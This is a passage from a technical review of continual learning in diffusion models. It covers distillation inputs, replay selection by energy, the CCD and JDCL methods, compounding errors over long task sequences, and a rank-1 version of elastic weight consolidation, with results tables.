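The teacher's images were best on every measure. Of the two inputs that are easier to obtain, noise gave better images and the new task's images gave a more even mix of classes. The more even mix did little to help the classifier, which reached only 35% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 63% for noise. The old classes were evidently still present, but their images were too poor for the classifier to learn from.

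At the highest noise levels, pure noise is almost exactly the right input, which helps explain why it works despite containing no shirts or cats. At level 700, the share of signal $a_t$ is only 0.007, so a noisy shirt is very nearly pure noise. *Consistent Distribution Matching for Data-Free Diffusion Distillation* (2026), which deals with distillation for fast sampling, similarly notes that a teacher's guidance becomes more reliable as its inputs get noisier, because they look more like those it was trained on. The highest noise levels are also where Zając and colleagues found that fine-tuning does the most damage. At level 50, where the signal share is 0.97, pure noise is nothing like a real input, but fine-tuning hardly harms the model there.

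Meaningless inputs can also preserve a simple rule. In the one-pixel Gaussian example, the teacher's noise prediction is $x\sin\varphi$, a straight line. A student restricted to straight lines that matches the teacher on pure noise will match it on every other input too. A real network is far more flexible. Matching on noise probably preserves behaviour that is much the same for all inputs, but leaves the network free to change its response to the faint outline of a boot, because random noise almost never contains one. Sampling depends on that response to settle on a class. This would explain why noise gave fairly good images with poor balance. Masip and colleagues found that both low-compute inputs shifted the output towards the current task, and they also suspected that the inputs were too unlike real images of the old classes.

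The CIFAR-10 results for different numbers of teacher steps fit this explanation. Distilling on the unrecognisable two-step images worked barely better than distilling on noise, while the recognisable ten-step images gave a much more even mix of classes.

### Two targets for one noisy image

Distilling on the new task's images brings back the conflict that Zhai and colleagues avoided in *Lifelong GAN* by making auxiliary inputs. The ordinary loss asks for the noise in a coat, and the distillation loss asks for whatever a model that has never seen a coat would predict. Let $m(x,t)$ again be the average noise in noisy new images at $x$. Setting the derivative of the combined loss to zero gives the best prediction:

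$$\varepsilon^*(x,t)=\frac{\frac1i\,m(x,t)+\big(1-\frac1i\big)\lambda\,\varepsilon_T(x,t)}{\frac1i+\big(1-\frac1i\big)\lambda}$$

The student converges to a weighted average of the two targets. In generative distillation, the weights also depend on the densities of new and old images at $x$. Here both losses use the same images, so the densities cancel and the weights are the same at every $x$. With $\lambda$ at 1.25, the new target gets 44% of the weight in the second task and 17% in the fifth, even when $x$ is a clear picture of a bag.

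A one-pixel case shows how bad the compromise can be. Let the old pixels centre on 0 and the new ones on 4, both with standard deviation 1. At noise angle $\varphi$, the teacher predicts $x\sin\varphi$, and the right answer for new pixels is $(x-4\cos\varphi)\sin\varphi$. Giving the new target 44% of the weight produces

$$\varepsilon^*=(x-1.78\cos\varphi)\sin\varphi$$

which is exactly the right prediction for pixels centred on 1.78. A student that learned this perfectly would generate a single cluster between the two tasks, and most of its output would be values that are unusual in both. With density weights, an ideal student generates two separate clusters, as it should.

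This is less of a problem with real images. Under heavy noise, a given input is almost equally likely to have come from a coat or a shirt, so constant weights are close to the correct ones, which may be why the mix of classes stayed fairly even. Under very light noise, the teacher can denoise a coat reasonably well without having been trained on coats. Most of the harm probably comes from intermediate noise levels, where the teacher's prediction would turn the coat into a garment it was trained on. Masip and colleagues found that image quality fell steadily from task to task and that more artefacts appeared than with noise.

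Changing $\lambda$ cannot remove the conflict. Raising it makes the student worse at coats, and lowering it weakens the teacher's influence. Neither change adds noisy images of shirts to the inputs, so the student's behaviour on shirts depends on how it happens to generalise from coats.

### Which old images are forgotten first

If the trainer can test only some of the old images, it helps to know which ones the model is most likely to lose. Takeda, Oizumi and Karakida (2026), in *Continual Learning in Modern Hopfield Networks with an Application to Diffusion Models*, studied this with an energy borrowed from a mathematical model of memory. For stored images $x_i$, the energy of an image $x$ is

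$$E(x)=\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2-\frac1\kappa\ln\sum_i e^{\kappa\,x_i\cdot x}$$

where $\kappa$ sets how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. When all images have the same length, one that resembles many others has low energy, and an isolated one has high energy. In the memory model, an isolated image sits in a steep, narrow valley, so a small change to the landscape lifts it further than an image in a broad valley shared with its neighbours. Takeda and colleagues modelled a new task as a small random rotation of all the stored images and proved that, under their assumptions, outliers lose more.

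They also calculated how much replaying one image helps others. Replaying an image recovers about half of that image's extra loss. For another image in the same cluster, it recovers a fraction of about $e^{-\kappa(1-c)}$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between the two, and for an unrelated image about $e^{-\kappa}$. With the values from one of their synthetic tests ($\kappa=8$ and $c=0.35$), those fractions are about 0.6% and 0.03%.

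To test this on diffusion models, they split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained a DDPM from scratch on the two tasks in turn. After the second task, they measured each model's error in restoring every first-task image from a high noise level. In both models, the error was higher for images that had higher energy before the second task. They found the same pattern when they trained a DDPM on handwritten digits and then on the same digits rotated by 30 degrees.

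They then mixed 5,000 stored images from the first task with the 25,000 images of the second. Replaying the highest-energy images greatly reduced the error on outliers but did little for the rest. Replaying the lowest-energy images helped less, but it helped many more of the typical images. For the DDPM, high-energy images reduced the total error most, followed by a random selection and then low-energy images.

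This is awkward for generative distillation, because a teacher that samples in few steps mainly produces typical images. Using more teacher steps would produce more of the unusual ones. A trainer could also generate a surplus and keep the high-energy images, but calculating the energy requires the stored images of the old task, which may be gone. Earlier generated images might work as the reference set, but the selection would then miss whatever the sampler had already missed.

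It's too early to recommend choosing outliers for distillation. Takeda and colleagues replayed real images without a teacher, and they measured reconstruction error at one noise level, not FID or class balance. A teacher is also most likely to be wrong on rare images, and copying its predictions on them would preserve those mistakes. A mixture of typical and unusual inputs seems safer until someone tests choosing outliers with generated images.

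### Knowledge that the inputs miss

A student can learn about images it never sees, but it may not retain what it learns. In *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains*, Michel, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one student on a series of teachers, each of which became unavailable before the next arrived. The networks were image classifiers, and the student learned to match the teachers' logits (raw class scores). The images came from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. The task was to identify an image's group, and each of five domains contained one class from every group. Each teacher covered domain 0 and one other domain, with over 95% accuracy on both.

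When the student learned from the first teacher on images from domain 0 alone, it reached 93% accuracy on that domain but only 38% on domain 1, which the teacher had also learned. Adding images from domain 4, which no teacher had been trained on, raised the student's accuracy on domain 1 to 77%. The student apparently learned something about domain 1 from the teacher's uncertain scores on these unfamiliar images. When the student then learned from a second teacher, which had learned domain 2 instead, its accuracy fell to 43% on domain 1 and reached 80% on domain 2.

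To slow this loss, Michel and colleagues also made the student match its own previous version on the unfamiliar images. In their main comparison, this raised final accuracy on domain 1 from 49% to 71% but lowered accuracy on the newest domain from 85% to 74%. Results also depended on the choice of unfamiliar images. Photographs of birds helped plain distillation less than images from domain 4 did, and handwritten digits gave slightly lower average accuracy than using domain 0 alone.

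Distilling a diffusion model on the new task's images resembles this experiment, since the student has to learn about shirts through pictures of coats. One important difference is that the second teacher in Michel and colleagues' sequence had no knowledge of domain 1, whereas in generative distillation every teacher is the student's own predecessor and retains whatever knowledge of the earlier tasks has survived. Another is that the experiment distilled class scores rather than noise predictions. Even so, Masip and colleagues saw a steady decline when distilling on new data, as one would expect if knowledge not covered by the inputs passes only partly from each version of the model to the next.

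## Further targets and a second teacher

In generative distillation, the teacher and the student receive the same noisy image, the student learns to match only the teacher's noise prediction, and the only teacher is an earlier copy of the model. Two designs from 2024 and 2025 modify this setup. Continual Consistency Diffusion (CCD) gives the student more quantities to match and uses stored real images instead of generated ones, but it works only when distillation has a tiny weight in the loss. Joint Diffusion Models in Continual Learning (JDCL) adds a second teacher that has specialised in the new task, and it works best when distillation makes up almost the whole loss.

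### The three terms of CCD

*How can Diffusion Models Evolve into Continual Generators?* (Liu, Ji and Chen, 2025) introduced CCD for models that receive a class label. CCD keeps a limited buffer of real images from earlier tasks. Liu, Ji and Chen saw benefits in generative replay but rejected it because generating old images for every batch would make training take two or three times as long. The formulas and results below are from the June 2025 version of the paper. The August revision, *CCD* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), renamed the label term.

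Each training step pairs a new image $x_0$ that has label $y$ with a stored image $x'_0$ that has label $y'$, and adds noise to both. The student trains on both with the ordinary diffusion loss, which amounts to experience replay. CCD then adds three terms, each with its own weight:

$$L_{\text{noise}}=\tfrac12\,d^{\top}\Phi\,d,\qquad d=\varepsilon_T(x'_t,y',t)-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,y,t)$$

$$L_{\text{mean}}=\frac{a_t}{1-a_t}\,\lVert\mu_\theta(x_t,t)-\mu_T(x'_t,t)\rVert^2$$

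$$L_{\text{label}}=\sqrt{\frac{a_t}{1-a_t}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(h_T(\cdot\mid x'_0)\,\big\Vert\,h_\theta(\cdot\mid x_0)\big)$$

The noise term is a squared difference between noise predictions in which the matrix $\Phi$ gives some directions more weight than others. Liu and colleagues build $\Phi$ by multiplying a gradient by its transpose and averaging. Their formula uses the gradient of the logarithm of the teacher's noise prediction, but noise predictions can be negative, where the logarithm is undefined. They presumably mean the log density of noisy images, whose gradient is $-\varepsilon_T/\sqrt{1-a_t}$. If so, then for a single image the term counts only the part of $d$ along the teacher's prediction. For a 32 × 32 greyscale image, it multiplies the square of that part by several hundred.

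In the mean term, $\mu$ is the centre of a DDPM denoising step, computed from noise predictions made without labels. The term's weight keeps growing as the noise gets lighter, although Liu and colleagues describe it as emphasising the middle noise levels. In the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the weight is 0.085 at level 500, about 33 at level 50 and about 10,000 at level 1.

In the label term, $h$ is a small classifier attached near the end of the network. The term compares the old classifier's probabilities for the stored image with the new classifier's probabilities for the new image. It is meant to preserve meaning shared across tasks, not to classify images accurately.

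### What the bound assumes

Liu and colleagues derive these terms from a theorem that is meant to bound the difference between two tasks' noise predictions. It rests on several assumptions:

- Given a clean image and its label, both tasks add noise in the same way, and their denoising steps have the same variance. Both conditions hold if the tasks share a noise schedule.
- The means of the two denoising steps respond almost identically to small changes in the noisy image. This is plausible for similar tasks.
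- The label is independent of the noisy image. This is roughly true under heavy noise, but a lightly noised shirt still looks like a shirt.
- Once the label is known, the noisy image provides no further information about the clean one. This holds only for pure noise.

The assumption about labels removes information the model needs. In Liu and colleagues' own derivation, a label changes the noise prediction only because the noisy image carries information about the class. Without that information, a model that receives labels would behave like one that does not.

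The proof also applies Jensen's inequality to gradients, but knowing that one function is never below another does not determine which has the larger slope. Even if this step were valid, a small difference between two tasks' predictions would not show that the model remembers well, because perfect models of shirts and coats should make different predictions. The theorem is better treated as motivation for the three terms than as a guarantee against forgetting.

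### An old image for the teacher and a new one for the student

Oddly, the two networks in CCD process different images. For example, the teacher receives a stored image of a shirt while the student receives a new image of a coat. For the mean and label terms, the student also receives some stored images, but these are not matched with the teacher's.

Suppose the noise in the two images is independent and the loss is an ordinary squared difference. The best prediction for any noisy coat is then the teacher's average prediction over all noisy shirts. An ideal teacher predicts the average noise given each noisy shirt, and these predictions average to zero. The noise term therefore pulls the student's predictions on coats towards zero. If it had the same weight as the ordinary loss, the student would predict, and so remove, only half the noise in each coat.

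The formulas do not specify whether the two images share the same noise. If they do, the teacher's prediction for the shirt is a reasonable estimate of the noise in the coat. But the ordinary loss already provides the exact noise, so the estimate adds little, and it still does not teach the student to denoise a shirt.

The mean term has a further problem, because each mean contains the noisy image itself. To match the teacher's mean exactly, the student would have to predict

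$$\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)=\varepsilon_T(x'_t,t)+\frac{\sqrt{1-a_t}}{\beta_t}\,(x_t-x'_t)$$

At level 500, this adds 96 times the difference between the two noisy images to the teacher's prediction. A student that came close to matching this target could not denoise at all.

With small weights, the terms might still help by limiting how much the student adapts to new data. Giving both networks the same stored image would be a good test, but the ablation does not include it.

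### Results on four datasets

Liu and colleagues tested CCD on MNIST, split into five tasks, and on CIFAR-100 (everyday objects), Flowers102 and CUB-200 (birds), each split into ten. They resized all images to 32 × 32 pixels and computed FID from 2,048 generated images, a small sample. The table gives the mean FID over all tasks at the end of training.

| Method | Stored images | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | Flowers102 | CUB-200 | Mean |
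|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No continual learning | all | 5.0 | 66.0 | 21.2 | 35.8 | 32.0 |
| Plain distillation | 0 | 62.8 | 114.2 | 102.5 | 157.7 | 109.3 |
| EWC | 0 | 119.3 | 110.1 | 104.9 | 165.2 | 124.9 |
| L2 penalty | 0 | 105.3 | 134.3 | 153.5 | 125.5 | 129.7 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 0 | 85.4 | 145.1 | 148.0 | 142.9 | 130.3 |
| Memory-Aware Synapses | 0 | 291.7 | 146.8 | 105.0 | 128.7 | 168.0 |
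| C-LoRA | 0 | 106.7 | 134.6 | 369.6 | 142.9 | 188.4 |
| Experience replay | 512 | 97.6 | 94.2 | 88.4 | 130.6 | 102.7 |
| A-GEM | 512 | 94.7 | 96.9 | 89.4 | 121.7 | 100.7 |
| CCD | 512 | 79.8 | 96.3 | 86.1 | 121.2 | 95.8 |
| Experience replay | 2,560 | 73.6 | 103.4 | 67.9 | 373.5 | 154.6 |
| A-GEM | 2,560 | 69.8 | 104.6 | 66.4 | 103.8 | 86.1 |
| CCD | 2,560 | 67.5 | 101.5 | 65.3 | 106.9 | 85.3 |
| Experience replay | 5,120 | 60.4 | 103.3 | 67.2 | 136.0 | 91.7 |
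| A-GEM | 5,120 | 68.6 | 103.9 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 77.1 |
| CCD | 5,120 | 49.0 | 102.1 | 65.0 | 67.0 | 70.8 |

Like EWC, the L2 penalty, Synaptic Intelligence and Memory-Aware Synapses penalize changes to the weights. C-LoRA trains small additions to the weights, and A-GEM corrects any update that would raise the loss on stored images.

Plain distillation had the best mean among the six methods without stored images, at 109.3, though this is more than three times the 32.0 reached without continual learning. On MNIST it beat even CCD with 2,560 stored images, but on the birds only EWC did worse. The table has no row for fine-tuning, so it does not show whether any of these methods is better than fine-tuning with no protection against forgetting.

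CCD had the best mean at every buffer size, but most of its advantage comes from a few cells. With 5,120 images, almost four fifths of its lead over A-GEM comes from MNIST. With 2,560, its large lead over experience replay comes mainly from replay's single collapse on the birds, where it reached 373.5. Without the birds, the means would be 78.1 for CCD and 81.6 for replay.

Storing more old images did not close the gap to training on all the data. The largest buffer could hold more than 60% of the images in Flowers102, yet CCD's FID on that dataset was still about three times the reference score, so a shortage of old images is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

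CIFAR-100 was the weakest case. CCD scored slightly worse than experience replay with 512 images and only one or two points better with the larger buffers, and both methods got worse as the buffer grew. Liu and colleagues suggest that its tasks have too little in common, so strong pressure to retain shared knowledge can interfere with later learning. They also suspect that the quality of the stored images matters more than their number. In their samples, no method could still generate images from the first CIFAR-100 task. On MNIST, CCD still generated the digit 0 but had lost the digit 1, while experience replay and A-GEM had lost both.

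Liu and colleagues cite generative distillation but do not include it as a baseline. Their comparison therefore cannot show whether CCD's stored images and extra terms work better than matching predictions on images the teacher generates.

### What each term adds, and a weight that is too strong

The ablation used MNIST with 5,120 stored images. After each task, FID is averaged over the tasks learned so far. The running FID in the table is the mean of these averages over the whole sequence.

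| Terms added to replay of stored images | Final FID | Running FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 48.8 |
| Noise | 57.9 | 45.5 |
| Noise and mean | 56.7 | 38.1 |
| Noise and label | 50.7 | 43.8 |
| All three | 49.0 | 40.1 |

The noise term and the label term account for most of the improvement in the final FID. Adding the label term to the other two made the running FID slightly worse.

These differences may not be very reliable. The method in the first row should closely resemble experience replay with 5,120 images, but it scored 67.6 with a running FID of 48.8, while experience replay scored 60.4 with a running FID of 135.2 in the main comparison. If two such similar methods can differ that much, a ten-point gain from one term is hard to interpret without repeated runs.

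CCD is also very sensitive to the weight on the noise term. The best value on MNIST was 0.00001. Increasing it to 0.001 raised the final FID from 49.0 to 293.4, which Liu and colleagues attribute to relying too much on the previous model. The mismatched images may explain the increase better. Given the size of $\Phi$, a weight of 0.001 would make the pull towards zero about as strong as the ordinary loss in some directions, so the student would leave much of the noise in its images. In generative distillation, by contrast, a weight of 0.75 worked well because both networks processed the same image.

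Too small a weight also hurt results on MNIST, where the running FID at 0.0000001 was 18% worse than at the best value. But the other datasets did best with all three weights at about that level, where the terms have very little influence. This fits CCD's small lead over experience replay on the flowers and CIFAR-100.

### Training a second teacher

Skierś and Deja (2024), in *Joint Diffusion Models in Continual Learning*, mainly wanted to preserve a classifier, which they trained on generated images. A separate classifier learns old classes only from these images, so it suffers from every flaw in them. To demonstrate this, they trained a classifier on real CIFAR-10 images and then continued on generated ones, and its accuracy dropped sharply. The drop was smaller for a network that both generated and classified images, and distillation reduced it for both networks.

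JDCL therefore uses one network for both purposes. It averages the features from each depth of the diffusion model into a single vector, and a two-layer classifier predicts the class from that vector. The whole network has 56.3 million parameters, compared with 64.7 million for a separate diffusion model and classifier.

JDCL learns each new task in two stages:

1. It copies the current model and trains the copy only on the new task's real images. This local model can forget the old tasks, because the current model is still available.
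2. The current model, now frozen, generates images of the earlier tasks, and the local model generates images of the new one. Each labels its own images. A student that starts from the current model's weights then trains on the two sets together, and for every image it learns to match the teacher that generated it.

For a teacher $T$ and a generated image $\tilde{x}_0$, the distillation loss is

$$D_T(\tilde{x})=\lVert\varepsilon_T(\tilde{x}_t,t)-\varepsilon_\theta(\tilde{x}_t,t)\rVert^2+0.001\,H\big(h_T(\tilde{x}_0),\,h_\theta(\tilde{x}_0)\big)$$

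where $H$ is the cross-entropy between the two networks' class probabilities. The full loss in the second stage is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\,D_{\text{old}}(\tilde{x})+\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\,D_{\text{local}}(\tilde{x})+\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\,L_{\text{joint}}(\tilde{x})$$

Here $L_{\text{joint}}$ is the ordinary training loss, with the noise actually drawn and the teacher's label as targets. Its weight $\omega$ is only 0.01.

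The student in the second stage trains only on generated images, even for the new task. To compensate, JDCL's teachers sample carefully, using 250 DDIM steps, but they generate images only once per task. On CIFAR-10, they generate 1,000 images per class, a fifth of the number of real images. This takes about 13% of the training time.

In theory, the second teacher is unnecessary. Palma and colleagues show for flow matching that training on real new data gives, on average, the same gradient as matching a perfect model of that data. The same holds for noise prediction, because a perfect teacher predicts the average of the noise drawn. Any benefit from the local model must therefore come from the imperfections of real training or from the classifier.

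### The contribution of each part

After the five tasks of CIFAR-10, JDCL classified 83.7% of test images correctly. Removing parts of the method reduced this considerably:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 83.7% |
| Separate generator and classifier | 68.4% |
| No distillation | 48.2% |
| No two-stage training | 36.7% |
| Separate networks and no distillation | 32.7% |

Skierś and Deja attribute the performance to synergy between the parts, but the gains from distillation and from sharing the network are additive. Distillation raises accuracy by 35.5 points with a shared network and 35.7 points with separate ones, while sharing the network adds about 15 points with or without distillation.

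Removing the two-stage procedure hurt performance the most. Without it, the model learned each new task more accurately but forgot the first task much faster. One possible reason is that single-stage training mixes generated old images with real new ones. A classifier can then separate old classes from new ones by detecting signs that an image is generated, which fails on real test images. When both sets come from diffusion models, this shortcut largely disappears. The experiments do not test this explanation, which would require a version that uses the local model's images without its predictions, or its predictions without its images.

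JDCL also did well in broader comparisons, for which most of the rival results come from earlier papers. All figures are final accuracies in per cent:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | ImageNet, 100 classes, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 19.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| *Learning without Forgetting* | 49.6 | 37.5 | 27.9 | 33.9 |
| Replay from a diffusion model | 59.0 | 28.3 | 15.9 | 23.9 |
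| GUIDE | 64.5 | 41.7 | 26.1 | 39.1 |
| JDCL | 83.7 | 48.0 | 29.0 | 54.5 |
| Continual training with all old data kept | 86.4 | 73.1 | 64.2 | 50.6 |

On CIFAR-10, JDCL came close to training on all the old data, and on ImageNet it did better. On CIFAR-100 it fell far behind, especially with ten tasks.

In the conference version of the paper, Skierś and Deja report 90.2% accuracy on the 20 classes of the first CIFAR-100 task when the model had just learned them. Accuracy on those classes fell to 82.9%, 75.1%, 62.3% and 39.6% after each of the four later tasks. GUIDE's accuracy fell further, from 85.1% to 10.6%.

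Most of JDCL's decline was probably due to forgetting. They attribute it more to the growing difficulty of the problem, since the classifier has to choose among 20 classes at the start and 100 at the end. But their reference model faced the same growing number of classes with all the old data available, and its accuracy on earlier tasks dropped by an average of only 7.8 points, compared with 37.2 for JDCL.

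### Image quality and computing time

Skierś and Deja also compared JDCL's images with those from an ordinary diffusion model trained with generative replay. Besides FID, they measured precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real images that the generator covers.

| Method | CIFAR-10: FID | Precision | Recall | CIFAR-100: FID | Precision | Recall |
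|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative replay | 49.6 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 50.4 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| JDCL | 32.1 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 39.9 | 0.71 | 0.27 |

On CIFAR-100, JDCL gained precision but lost slightly on recall, so its images were more convincing but covered a little less of the real variety. This suits a classifier that needs clearly recognisable examples, but a generator could gradually lose unusual images. The comparison also leaves out generative distillation, so it does not isolate the second teacher's effect on image quality.

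The improvement takes a lot of computation. On a single A100 graphics card, JDCL took 53.8 hours on the CIFAR-10 sequence, compared with 28.0 for replay from a diffusion model and 30.6 for GUIDE. Reducing JDCL's numerical precision cut the time to 27.2 hours but lowered its score by 5.6 points to 78.1%, still well above both other methods.

Separating the stages lets the local model use whatever training method suits the new data. Skierś and Deja used this to learn from images that mostly had no labels. With labels on 0.8% of CIFAR-10, JDCL reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 73.7% for the best competing method, which stored 5,120 images. On CIFAR-100, JDCL did worse, with 22.2% against 27.5%, which Skierś and Deja think happened because the classifier's training signal was too weak.

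### Keeping and learning

CCD and JDCL suggest that the strength of distillation matters less than what the student has to match. In CCD, the teacher's prediction is for a different image from the one the student is processing, so distillation soon interferes with learning. In JDCL, all predictions are for the same image, and one of the teachers has learned the new task, so the student can learn it by distillation too.

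JDCL works even without the ordinary loss. Setting $\omega$ to zero lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, which is within the random variation between runs. Raising it to 0.5 lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, and raising it to 1 by 10.4 points. This pattern is the reverse of CCD's collapse. The ordinary loss in JDCL's second stage treats generated images as data, so giving it more weight brings back the weakness of generative replay.

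Learning second-hand from a local model gave JDCL a worse FID than generative replay on newly learned CIFAR-100 tasks (22.8 against 19.8), but JDCL's FID on earlier tasks later rose by less (7.8 against 10.2). Generative feature replay, which replays a classifier's internal features instead of images, restricts learning much further. It kept more accuracy than JDCL on the first CIFAR-100 task (52.7% against 39.6%), but its accuracy was much lower on the last task (30.3% against 80.0%) and overall (34.8% against 48.0%).

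A trainer can directly set the balance between sources when the student matches each one on its own inputs. Palma and colleagues tested this with trajectory replay, which matches the old model at intermediate points of its sampling runs and trains normally on new data. They used two clusters of points as tasks and varied the weight on the old model from 0.1 to 0.9. The share of the updated model's generated points that fell in the old cluster closely followed the weight.

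On images, the best weight depended on the measure. On CIFAR-10, choosing the weight by validation FID gave a final FID of 31.4 and a class-frequency divergence of 0.27. Giving every task an equal share worsened the FID to 38.6 but improved the divergence to 0.24, close to generative distillation's 38.5 and 0.23. On Fashion-MNIST, equal shares cut the divergence from 0.19 to 0.07 and raised the FID only from 21.1 to 22.1, while generative distillation had an FID of 25.5 and a divergence of 0.29.

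## Inherited errors over long task sequences

In generative distillation, the student from one task becomes the teacher for the next, so the next student copies its mistakes. Palma and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. Stopping the teacher's sampling early limits the sampler's error, but each update still inherits the previous model's approximation error, which may compound over long sequences. This weakness hardly shows over five tasks, the longest sequence they tested.

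### How small deviations add up

Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the network after task $k$, and let $d$ be the root-mean-square difference between two networks' noise predictions on noisy shirts from the first task. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_n)\le\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}d(\varepsilon_k,\varepsilon_{k+1})$$

The total drift is at most the sum of the deviations at each handover from teacher to student. Distillation keeps each deviation small, but the number of handovers grows with the number of tasks. If each student's predictions differ from its teacher's by 1% of the noise's standard deviation, the drift is at most 4% after five tasks (four handovers) and 19% after twenty (19 handovers). It reaches these limits only if all the deviations point the same way. Unrelated deviations partly cancel, so the typical drift is 2% after four handovers and 4.4% after 19.

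In practice, deviations probably partly cancel and partly accumulate. Each new task changes the weights in a different direction, which makes errors more likely to cancel. But if a sampler never generates striped shirts, they are missing from the replayed data each time a model is distilled into its successor, and those errors add up.

The same inequality holds for total variation distance, so guarantees about image quality also weaken with each handover. If 90% of the first model's shirts pass a quality test and each student stays within 0.02 of its teacher, at least 82% will still pass after five tasks, but the guarantee falls to 52% after twenty.

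The distillation loss does not reveal this drift because it compares the student only with its immediate teacher. It also restarts at zero with every task, since the student begins as a copy of that teacher. The loss can therefore be as low at the twentieth task as at the second. Detecting the drift requires a fixed reference, such as stored test images or an early copy of the network.

Scores pooled over all tasks can also hide inherited errors. In the microscopy experiment of Palma and colleagues, their method ended with a pooled FID of 17.2 after only two updates, but its FID on the oldest batch was near 40. Part of that difference may arise because a single batch contains fewer images.

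### Twenty ImageNet tasks

Wang and colleagues ran a much longer test. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 20 tasks of 50 and shrank the photographs to 32 × 32 pixels. The network received class labels, and the student trained on a buffer of 1,300 images per class generated by the teacher, about as many as the real dataset has.

With distillation alone, the model ended at an average FID of 69.0 with forgetting of 46.2. A model trained on all the classes together reached an FID of 11.7. Subtracting forgetting from the average FID gives 22.8, the mean FID of the tasks when the model had just learned them, so most of the final error came from degradation after that point. The average FID levelled off between about the sixth and eleventh tasks and then climbed. Samples of a hornbill, an early class, grew steadily noisier.

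Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulated from imperfect replay. A constant deviation per handover would produce a fairly steady rise, so the late divergence suggests that the deviations grew. That could happen once the next student has to match its teacher on noisy samples.

The weighting may have contributed too. As written, the loss weights the new task as heavily as all the old ones combined. By the twentieth task, the 950 old classes share half the weight and the 50 new classes share the other half, so each old class has a nineteenth of the weight of a new one. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the forgetting score has a standard error of 12.9 over three seeds.

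### Elastic weight consolidation

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose keeping distillation and adding a version of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the weight penalty that James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017.

Let $\theta_k^*$ be the weights at the end of task $k$. Around that point, the loss on task $k$ forms roughly a bowl, steep in some directions and almost flat in others. EWC estimates the shape of the bowl while the task's data is still available, then adds it to the loss for every later task:

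$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k(\theta-\theta_k^*)^\top F_k\,(\theta-\theta_k^*),\qquad F_k=\mathbb{E}\big[g\,g^\top\big]$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss on a single training example, and $F_k$ is the Fisher information matrix, estimated from those gradients. The penalty is high for moving the weights in directions where the gradients are large. The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. A Gaussian centred on $\theta_k^*$ summarises what the old data implied about the weights and serves as the prior for the next task.

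The matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, or 100 trillion for a network with ten million weights. Most implementations therefore keep only the diagonal, which gives one importance value per weight and ignores how weights act together. Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, so all four entries of $F$ are 1. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged, and the full matrix gives a penalty of 0. Raising both by 1 changes the output, and the penalty is 4. The diagonal alone gives a penalty of 2 in both cases, which is too high for the first change and too low for the second.

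The matrix in this example has rank 1, because a single direction, (1, 1), describes it completely. Wang and colleagues found that the Fisher matrix of a diffusion model is also nearly rank 1, especially at high noise levels.

### Why gradients line up under heavy noise

When an image is almost entirely noise, the best estimate of the noise is almost the noisy image itself. The network therefore has to do little more than copy its input at the right scale. For a one-pixel image $x$, this means predicting $r x$, where the scale $r$ depends on the weights. The loss $\tfrac12(\varepsilon-rx)^2$ has the gradient

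$$g=(rx-\varepsilon)\,x\,\nabla_\theta r$$

The scalar in front of $\nabla_\theta r$ varies from one example to the next, but the direction is always the same. The Fisher matrix is therefore a multiple of $\nabla_\theta r\,(\nabla_\theta r)^\top$, which has rank 1. Under light noise, the right prediction depends on what the image shows, so different images can produce gradients in different directions.

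Extending this to many pixels is harder. Wang and colleagues assume that the network acts as a linear map $A$ trained to multiply its input by a number $\gamma$. The gradient is then $(A-\gamma I)\,xx^\top$, up to a constant. Their proof replaces the matrix $xx^\top$, which differs for every image, with the number $\lVert x\rVert^2$. That step is valid for one pixel, or if the weights can change only a common scale, but not for linear maps in general. The case for the rank-1 form therefore depends mainly on their measurements.

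They trained a diffusion model on MNIST that was small enough to compute the full matrix. They took gradients from 1,024 images at each of nine noise levels and compared the matrix's eigenvalues, which show how much of it lies along each of its main directions. The second-largest eigenvalue was less than 40% of the largest at noise level 100 and 2.2% at level 700. At high noise levels, the largest eigenvalue accounted for about 99% of the total, compared with about 50% in a variational autoencoder. Approximating the matrix by its diagonal missed almost all of it, with a relative error near 1 at every noise level.

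The average gradients at different noise levels also pointed in nearly the same direction, so one vector per task can serve for all levels. Writing $\mu_k=\mathbb{E}[g]$ for that vector, the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k c_k\big(\mu_k^\top(\theta-\theta_k^*)\big)^2,\qquad c_k=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_k^\top g)^2\big]}{\lVert\mu_k\rVert^4}$$

The penalty restricts the weights in only one direction per earlier task. Computing $\mu_k$ takes about as much work as computing the diagonal, but the method has to store another vector for each task, whereas diagonal penalties can be merged into one. In theory, the estimate also fails at an exact minimum of the loss, where the average gradient is zero and has no direction, so it depends on training having stopped slightly short of the minimum.

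### Results with and without distillation

Wang and colleagues tested both penalties, alone and combined with distillation, on four datasets. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 each had five tasks. The table gives the final average FID followed by forgetting.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 102.6 / 93.7 | 104.0 / 88.0 | 115.4 / 72.5 | 265.9 / 67.9 |
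| Diagonal penalty | 62.2 / 51.1 | 99.9 / 81.7 | 128.6 / 74.4 | 86.1 / 34.2 |
| Rank-1 penalty | 65.2 / 58.3 | 96.9 / 82.1 | 120.0 / 77.4 | 74.3 / 41.3 |
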